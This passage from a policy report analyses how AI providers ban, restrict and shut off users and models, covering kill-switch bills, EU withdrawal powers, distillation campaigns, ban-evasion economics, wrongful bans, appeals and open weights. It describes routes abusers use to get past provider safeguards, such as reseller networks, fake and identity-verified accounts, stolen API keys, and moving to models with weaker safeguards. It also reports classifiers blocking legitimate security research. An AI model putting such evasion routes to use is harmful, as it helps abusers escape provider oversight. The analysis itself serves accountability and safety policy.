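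Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, have since sponsored bills that would replace the improvisation with explicit powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both bills as under consideration in September. Obernolte's Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* adds that, under Lieu's bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and that ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover systems trained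 with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary review process that President Trump set up in June. The framework for that process was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

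### The European Union's powers

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". In European product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also deals with what customers already have. The two differ little for a hosted model, because customers never receive a copy. The Commission's online text of *Article 93*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, shows no changes from this year's amendments to the Act.

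According to the Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a Commission request to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

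*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can first demand information, then evaluate the model, and then request measures. It may talk to the provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic (large-scale) risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A commitment like Anthropic's new classifier might have ended a European dispute while Fable 5 stayed online.

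Such a sequence gives both sides time to find out whether a bypass matters, but it would be too slow if criminals were already using one to attack hospitals. The Commission therefore created a faster route in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on August 10. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, such as to health, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This faster route is closer to what happened to Anthropic, except that the Commission has to identify a breach of a published law.

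A European withdrawal would probably also be easier to carry out precisely. The Act governs the EU's market, so the provider would need to know its customers' location, not their nationality. Location is easier to check, though people can disguise it. Anthropic already blocks access from inside China. Customers elsewhere could keep the model, but European companies would lose it even if they had done nothing wrong.

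The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but says it prefers to start with informal talks with providers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These are early steps, far short of ordering a withdrawal. Christoph warned before the powers took effect that the AI Office had too few staff for its job and that few independent experts could test the strongest models. If that is still true, the Commission might struggle to decide within a few hours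 whether a reported bypass is dangerous enough to justify shutting a model down.

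## Keeping removed users out and judging the effect

When a provider bans an account, the person behind it may return within a week, so the ban's effect depends on how much misuse came before it and what the person does next. Providers often publish how many accounts they have banned, but much less about what happened before and after.

### Routes back

The simplest way for a removed user to regain access is to open another account. A student might sign up again with a second email address, and organisations can do the same on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer) for distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies couldn't have opened ordinary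 accounts there.

A banned user can also go to a reseller, which holds many accounts and passes its customers' requests through them. The provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the person typing. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

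Many of a reseller's customers have probably never been banned. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that sell access to leading models, attributes the demand partly to prices that students and independent researchers can't afford, and partly to regional blocks, which affect the many AI researchers who work in China. These services break the provider's terms, but most of their customers are not trying to hurt anyone. In September, Anthropic described one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. Closing such an account cuts off all of its customers, and each can move to another reseller.

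Researchers outside the companies have also found a lot of unauthorised redistribution. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. The study covers only free access and published software, so it leaves out the commercial resellers that Anthropic describes. It also doesn't count the people who use the projects.

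Other people get in with a stolen API key. According to Anthropic, the thief can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, switched to victims' keys for their attacks when they found some. Another criminal group took an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it never got access.

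Replacing a stolen key is better than banning the customer, who is the victim of the theft. But replacing it fails if the thief still has malware on the customer's computer and can steal the new key too.

### The distillation campaigns

The accusations of February 2026 don't seem to have put the companies off. In its September report, Anthropic accused all three of them again, along with four others. It gave these totals for five of the seven:

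| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

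In February, Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in total, so the new figure for two weeks in July was about 80 times as high. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic had been building classifiers for this kind of traffic. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of using a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's.

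Alibaba's campaign is the clearest example of a banned user continuing through other accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies were apparently using the same reseller networks.

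Anthropic had already reported the campaign once. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) describes a June 10 letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the September total counts the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, at more than three times that daily rate, unless Anthropic later discovered earlier traffic that it had missed. Either the bans hadn't stopped Alibaba, or Anthropic knew about only part of the traffic when it wrote the letter.

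These figures and attributions all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. In the same letter, it asked Congress to penalise the companies responsible and to close loopholes that give Chinese labs access to advanced American chips. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, which makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm any of the numbers.

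Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang covered the letter for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission, which Tian's point about the method doesn't address. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. Beijing has rejected the claims in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and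 weapons* (2026).

### What it costs to come back

If a banned user can buy another account, the ban works like a fee. The fee per exchange is the price of an account divided by the number of exchanges the user gets from it before the provider closes it.

Suppose a company runs a campaign about the size of Alibaba's at its peak, sending 3 million exchanges a day through 5,000 fake accounts that cost $5 each. Every ten days the provider finds and bans all of the accounts, and the company buys 5,000 more for $25,000. Spread over the 30 million exchanges sent in that time, the accounts cost less than a tenth of a cent per exchange. The company also pays the provider's normal charges, which average 5 cents an exchange.

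| Price of an account | How long accounts last | Cost of accounts per exchange | Total with normal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Ten days | $0.0008 | About 5.1 cents |
| $5 | One day | $0.008 | About 5.8 cents |
| $50 | One day | $0.08 | About 13 cents |

Banning all 5,000 accounts every ten days adds less than 2% to the company's costs. Banning them daily makes the accounts ten times as expensive per exchange, but the total cost rises by only about a sixth. The bans become a major expense when the provider also manages to raise the price of an account to $50, because the company then pays more for accounts than for the model.

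Faster bans are more likely to hit honest customers by mistake, because a provider that acts after one day has less evidence than one that waits for ten. Providers can make accounts more expensive to obtain mostly by checking who opens them. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Fake accounts can still pass identity checks. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated was stockpiling accounts that had passed such checks on other companies' exchanges and marketplaces.

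The provider can also limit how much a new account may send. In the example, each account carries 600 exchanges a day. If the limit were 60, the company would need 50,000 accounts to keep the same pace, and the cost of accounts per exchange would rise tenfold. The limit would also apply to honest new customers, although probably few of them need 600 exchanges on their first day.

Another approach is to make the answers less useful to the person collecting them. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, and Anthropic considers the summaries less useful for training another model than the full text. The company in the example would stop collecting answers when an exchange was worth less to it than the 5 to 13 cents it paid.

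The calculation overestimates what thieves pay. Some resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards, and someone with a stolen key pays for neither the account nor the model. The calculation also matters little for people who want only a few answers. The abuser on the biology study app sent 50 requests a day, so even a $50 account that lasted one day would cost that person only a dollar a request. Raising the price of accounts can discourage distillation and spam, but it won't stop someone determined to get one dangerous answer. Stopping that person depends much more on whether the classifiers block the answer.

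### Time before the ban and time to return

The damage done before a ban depends partly on how long the provider takes to notice. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued their attack on a nonprofit. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

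These periods are long compared with the time an attack takes. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even if a provider had found the stolen key in half the time, the thieves would have had about ten days, enough for dozens of attacks at that speed. A provider would have to act within hours to prevent most of the harm in a case like this.

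A banned user may not stay away for long. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave covert access to Claude to life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic discovered the case because its biology classifier had blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid where the requests came from, and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. Meanwhile, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no stored requests to compare.

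How much of the time a persistent abuser has access depends on how long the provider takes to find them and how long they take to return. If a provider takes 20 days to find someone who then returns in 2 days, that person has access for 20 of every 22 days, or about 91% of the time. The provider could cut this to 50% by either finding the person in 2 days or making the return take 20 days. Finding people faster is better if the provider can manage it, because it also reduces the harm people do before their first ban.

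However, a slower ban is sometimes better. If a provider closes fake accounts one at a time, the people running them learn which accounts it has noticed and can replace them. Anthropic prefers to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so it can act against all of them together. This gives the abusers more time but leaves them with fewer spare accounts. The delay makes sense for distillation, where one more day adds only a little to a very large collection of model outputs. It would be much harder to justify if people were using the accounts to break into hospital computer systems.

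### Displacement

A user who stays away may be misusing a different model. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies in Anthropic's report, wanted to learn from the hacking skills of leading American models. According to Anthropic, it first tried Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

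Displacing a user to another model can be a good result if that model is much weaker. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses that might spread more easily among mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers would have blocked this on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. The researcher sent thousands of messages, but Anthropic estimated that the help was mostly clerical and far less than a stronger model could have given.

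Suppose a provider bans 100 people who would all have done the same amount of harm. Thirty give up, fifty move to a weaker model and do half as much harm, and twenty come back through a reseller and carry on as before. The total harm falls by 55%, even though seventy of the hundred are still misusing AI. If the weaker model improves until people can do 90% as much harm with it, the same ban reduces the harm by only 35%. A ban can therefore lose much of its value as the alternatives improve, even if nothing changes at the provider.

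Evidence from mid-2026 suggests that open-weight alternatives were usable but inconvenient. One expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because running open models took a lot of technical skill and computing power. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took a more worried view and described open-weight models as extremely useful for directing various hacking tasks. It cited an independent evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out only one to two months earlier, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

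By autumn, attackers seemed to find the alternatives good enough. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A ban by Anthropic or OpenAI can't stop someone from running an open model, and attackers can get round one by buying access through a reseller.

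Governments also use open models. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapting and retraining them for their own intelligence needs. That takes more skill than signing up with a reseller.

The evidence doesn't establish that bans drove attackers from hosted models to open ones between July and November. The NCSC's account doesn't show how many attackers used open models, how many used resellers, or whether a provider had banned any of them first. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. The agency also found that the exploited weaknesses were not new and that ordinary security practices would have prevented nearly everything it saw. For attacks of this kind, the victims' own defences probably make more difference than any provider's bans.

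Providers can make it harder for removed users to switch to another company by warning each other. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, although Anthropic believes antitrust rules hinder this. If Zhipu's employees moved to another company's model, that company could have a description of their accounts the next day. But a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could have trouble with all three.

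### Harm that continues after the ban

Banning a user does not disable tools they have already built that run without the provider's model. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce an intelligence report on any phone number without asking the user for a court order. Claude did most of the programming, and the finished platform runs on AI models on the customer's premises. Banning the account disrupted further development, but Anthropic acknowledged that the platform itself was unaffected.

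The ban may still have done some good, because software needs repairs and its owners usually want new features, and the consultant would have to do that work by hand or with another model. But the people under surveillance would not notice any difference on the day of the ban, so it would be misleading to count their case as harm prevented. The best time to stop the project was while the consultant was still building it. That would have been difficult, because much of the work on a phone-records database looks the same whether the customer is a telephone company or a spy agency.

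A company banned for distillation also keeps the answers it has already collected. Anthropic's own research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered could significantly improve a model. A ban after 100 million exchanges might therefore make little difference to the model the company is training, and the company could later publish that model's weights. Anthropic did detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, according to the February report. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

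Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion under false identities, are easier to interrupt because someone has to keep producing the material. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little attention from real readers. The ban may have come in time to stop them reaching more people, but the websites might have remained unread without it, since Anthropic also observed that influence operations often fail to find a genuine audience.

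### What ban counts leave out

The number of accounts a provider bans is a poor measure of how much harm it has prevented. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but only one for the platform in Mali, which monitored far more people. The 24,000 accounts in the February report belonged to three companies that wanted training data.

Banning accounts more often can also raise the number of bans. In the invented example, the company loses 5,000 accounts every ten days, an average of 500 a day. If the provider starts banning them daily, it closes 5,000 a day and can report ten times as many bans. The company still sends 3 million exchanges a day and pays less than a cent more for each. Someone who saw only the number of bans might think that misuse had risen sharply or that the provider had become ten times as good at preventing it.

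Counts also leave out everyone the provider did not detect. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the most sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other providers or open models to avoid monitoring, in which case Anthropic's reports understate those attackers' activity.

A provider could estimate how many abusers it misses on its own service with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose it looks for abusers in two separate ways, one based on what users request and the other on how they pay. The first finds 100 abusers, the second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second method found 40 of the first method's 100, so it seems to catch about 40% of abusers. If its 80 are 40% of the total, there are about 200 abusers. The two lists together contain 140, so about 60 have escaped both.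 The estimate is probably too low, because people who disguise their requests are likely to be careful about payment too, but it would be more informative than the number of bans alone.

Most of the other useful data is fairly simple. For each serious case, a provider could publish when the misuse began, when it banned the accounts, and when, if ever, it saw the same people again. It could label each case only by a broad category, such as spam or hacking, so that abusers learned nothing about how it found them. Providers could also track what resellers charge. If an account that cost $5 in January costs $50 in June, the controls are probably working, even if the number of bans has fallen. A falling price would suggest that getting back in had become easier.

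Displacement is harder to measure because no company can see where its former users have gone. By comparing the signs they use to recognise the same people, several providers could find out how many abusers moved between them, but not how many moved to open models. To learn that, they would need information from the victims of attacks and from agencies such as the NCSC, which see the damage whichever model the attacker used. Some outside data on attack software already exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running automated hacking software of the kind the NCSC described. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't show which AI models they use.

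A provider could also test a restriction directly. It could require identity checks for a random half of the accounts it suspects of resale, monitor the other half as usual, and compare how many in each group are still reselling access a month later. It couldn't responsibly do this with people it suspects of making weapons, because half of them would escape the stricter checks. The best evidence about what bans achieve will therefore probably come from resale and spam, and providers will have to judge the most dangerous cases with much less evidence.

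## Correcting wrongful cut-offs

Providers that act on weak evidence will sometimes ban people who did nothing wrong. When abusers are rare, most of the people that even a good detector flags are innocent. Careful review before a ban catches many of these mistakes. Users who are still wrongly banned have to persuade the provider to reverse the ban, often without knowing what prompted it.

### How innocent people lose access

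Most reports of wrongful bans come from the banned users themselves, and providers seldom comment, so these reports are better evidence of how mistakes can happen than of how often they do.

Classifiers sometimes seem to flag ordinary work as abuse. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for the security industry describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for offensive-security jobs. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse". A résumé for such a job is likely to list attack techniques, so a false positive is plausible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context.

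The way a person connects can also look suspicious. A provider looking for resellers will notice many people sharing one internet address, or one account used on many devices, but offices and people who work from several places can produce the same patterns. In *Appeal Request*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, suspected that a private network set-up had hidden their real address and led to a suspension. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a ChatGPT user thought the cause was working remotely on several devices, though neither user could be sure.

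People can also lose access along with the rest of their organisation. On April 17, 2026, the head of the company Belo complained that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 of its accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email didn't identify the rule that Belo had supposedly broken, and the only way to respond was a Google Form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and the cut-off was apparently a false positive.

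alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar shutdown that month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. The employee wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails, each worded as if it concerned only its recipient. They assumed someone's behaviour had triggered the ban, and wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites were to blame. The company's separate API account kept working and the company received a renewal bill, but its administrators couldn't see the usage or the bill because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. A day and a half later they were still waiting for a reply.

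A customer can also be banned for what someone else does with a stolen API key. One company used OpenAI's API only for three small demonstrations on its website, according to *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*. OpenAI deactivated the account over child safety and rejected the appeal. The company suspected that someone had stolen a key. If so, OpenAI's classifiers may have been right about the requests, and a reviewer who read only those requests would have confirmed the ban. When people appeal, OpenAI asks for the dates of any suspected break-in and details of charges they don't recognise, which could help a reviewer spot a theft.

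Finally, the provider can make an administrative mistake. In summer 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security professionals, and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and said the error was its own. The people affected still had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

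### A security researcher loses an account

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who goes by log4j online. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site CafeF, reports that OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and an appeal button.

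The researcher denied using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities and described the work as reverse engineering, or taking finished software apart to see how it works. Defenders do this to study malware and check products for flaws, and attackers do it to find flaws they can use.

Because of the ban, log4j lost about $500 and some saved-up resets of usage limits. The switch to other models was probably a bigger loss. For about two weeks before the ban, log4j had been buying computers to run AI at home, partly because OpenAI's cybersecurity checks kept interrupting and partly because a gateway's fees were too high. After the ban, log4j bought three more. By log4j's estimate, this makes sense only for someone who can spare $50,000 to $100,000. Most independent researchers would have to settle for weaker tools.

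It isn't clear that the television had anything to do with the ban. In announcing the ban, log4j didn't mention it, and as of October 28 OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it flagged, according to Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese outlet. It's also unclear whether log4j had applied for OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI may have seen something in the account that log4j left out, or it may have had only a classifier's score.

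IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, later said people shouldn't lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices. He described the blocks as largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. His comments support log4j's general complaint, but they don't establish what happened to that particular account.

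Matt Brown, a security consultant, told a similar story about cyber restrictions. He had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank. Providers want defenders to do this sort of work. But when defenders move to models on their own machines, providers lose customers and the chance to learn from their complaints which flags were wrong.

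### Notice, reasons, review and restoration

A fair process has to begin by telling users what has happened. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says that the company sends warnings for some violations before closing an account, and that users can contest warnings as well as bans. It also says that a notice about an extra safety check doesn't by itself mean that someone has broken the rules. Warnings are a poor fit for someone building a weapon, who could use the extra time to finish, but they give most other users a chance to explain themselves while they still have access.

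A notice to an organisation should reach its administrators and make clear whether it concerns one person or everyone. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic now lists paused organisations on a separate screen with a "Request a review" button. Such a screen would have spared the agricultural company's staff some of their confusion.

People also need a reason specific enough to answer. "Cyber Abuse" is too vague for someone who works with security software. A provider can't always quote the suspicious request without revealing how its detector works, but it could give the date and the broad kind of evidence, such as the content of requests, the payment method or the location. A user who knew the problem was an unfamiliar location could then tell OpenAI about a business trip without also having to explain their reverse engineering work.

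The next step is review by a person who is free to disagree with the classifier. The recruiter received a standard message upholding the ban and refusing further appeals, and took this as a sign that nobody had read the case. A person may have read it and sent a template, but a user can't tell if the reply doesn't address anything they wrote.

Reviewing appeals takes a lot of labour. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 130 people working full time for six months. A provider could shorten the queue by reviewing its least certain bans first and handling obviously fake accounts in groups. It could also give priority to people whose work has stopped, though every appellant would then have a reason to claim an emergency.

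Neither company promises an answer by a certain date in its instructions for appeals. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than normal. One OpenAI customer complained that a case was still open after two and a half months (*API Appeal stuck in escalation for 2.5 months*). Belo got an answer within a day, but only after its complaint had drawn wide attention online, and Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether the publicity was the reason. If publicity does speed up appeals, the process isn't very fair to customers without a large audience.

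If the provider decides that it banned a user by mistake, it should restore their conversations, unused credit and any special access they had, along with the login. It should also correct whatever caused the flag so the same work doesn't trigger another ban. Anthropic lets banned users export their data without contacting support, although it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. Exporting data is useful even when the ban is correct, because someone who broke a rule in one conversation may have years of harmless work in the others.

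### Blocks that OpenAI cannot undo

OpenAI's procedure for biology and chemistry has no step for unblocking individual users of other companies' apps. In June 2026, its documentation stated that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and the sentence was still there in late November.

Suppose OpenAI blocks a student who was using the biology app to ask about viruses for her thesis. The company that runs the app checks her coursework and concludes that she is honest, but OpenAI has no way to lift the block. The app could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked people from returning under new accounts, and it would see the same thing if the app were helping an abuser return.

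OpenAI reserves these blocks for violations in which it has high confidence, which should keep mistakes rare. But even if it were right 99% of the time, 10,000 blocks would include 100 innocent people with no remedy. It would be better to let blocks expire unless a reviewer renews them, or to let customers submit evidence for a second look. Either change would give some real abusers another chance, so OpenAI might reasonably exclude the most dangerous cases.

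The cybersecurity procedure is easier on people flagged by mistake, since they can appeal through OpenAI's support team during the seven-day suspension. The time limit may help them more than the appeal, because it ends the restriction even if nobody responds. But a week is still a long time for a company dealing with a break-in.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The totals below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *Transparency Hub*. The last two columns are calculated from those rounded totals.

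| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

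Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes or more willing to forgive. The totals may also not cover the same things in every edition, since Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy in the first two but also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries in the later ones.

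People who appeal aren't typical of everyone who gets banned, so the table doesn't show that 10.6% of Anthropic's bans were mistakes. An innocent person who has lost years of conversations has much more reason to appeal than someone who has lost one of 5,000 fake accounts. Some guilty people appeal too, since it takes only a few minutes.

The 0.37% is also a poor estimate, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Many innocent people might never see the email, or might give up and use another company's model. If one in ten innocent people appealed and reviewers recognised half of those, the 42,000 reversals would mean there were 840,000 wrongful bans, or about 7% of the total. If half appealed and reviewers recognised four in five, there would be 105,000 wrongful bans, or about 0.9%. The true number could be lower still if some of the reversals were second chances for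 people who had broken a rule.

Fake accounts also make the percentage of bans reversed look smaller. If resellers had opened 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk, the 42,000 reversals would amount to 3% of the remaining 1.4 million. An ordinary customer's risk of being banned is a separate figure, which depends on how many honest customers Anthropic has and how many of them it bans.

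A provider could estimate its rate of mistaken bans much better by re-examining a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed them. If careful reviewers found 30 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. Reviewing 1,000 bans at 20 minutes each would take one person about two months. The reviewers would miss some mistakes, but their estimate would still be more informative than either of the last two columns.

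### What European law requires

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a service's duties to a suspended user depend on what kind of service it is. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, all intermediaries, the broadest class, must explain in their terms when they may restrict users, including how they use algorithms and human review.

Hosting services, which store information for their users, must also follow Article 17. It requires them to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict someone, including by suspending or closing an account, because the information that person provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. A label like "Cyber Abuse" on its own would be hard to defend as specific.

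Online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, must also run a complaints system. Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain and requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely and non-arbitrary way. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so software can't settle them alone. Small companies are mostly exempt.

AI models don't fit neatly into these classes. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it can search the web, making it the first AI assistant with this status. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. That assessment might cover wrongful bans, but the designation doesn't by itself give a banned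 user the rights in Articles 17 and 20, which apply to hosting services and platforms.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function. They compare Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

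A user in Paris could argue that a chatbot with saved conversations is a hosting service, and that a ban over a saved conversation requires a statement of reasons. That argument would be harder to make about a ban for opening an account in an unsupported country, because the ban has nothing to do with what the user wrote. Business customers who use an API may have an even weaker case, because a service that computes an answer and keeps no copy isn't obviously hosting anything. They would probably have to rely on their contracts.

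## Why the controls stop working once weights are released

Everything a provider does to cut someone off happens on computers it controls, and a person who runs a downloaded model sends nothing to those computers. After OpenAI banned the security researcher log4j, for example, the researcher bought more computers to run models at home, where no provider could impose another ban. Abusers can also avoid bans by running downloaded models.

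### The five restrictions on a downloaded copy

| Restriction | What the provider acts on | What happens with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | An account, API key or end-user identifier | The copy answers anyone who can use the computer |
| Frequency limit | A request counter on the provider's server | Only the hardware limits the speed |
| Capability or feature restriction | A server setting or a classifier | Whoever runs the copy chooses the settings and filters |
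| Use-case restriction | Logs of what customers do | Any logs stay with the person who runs the copy |
| Shutdown | The running service | The copy keeps running |

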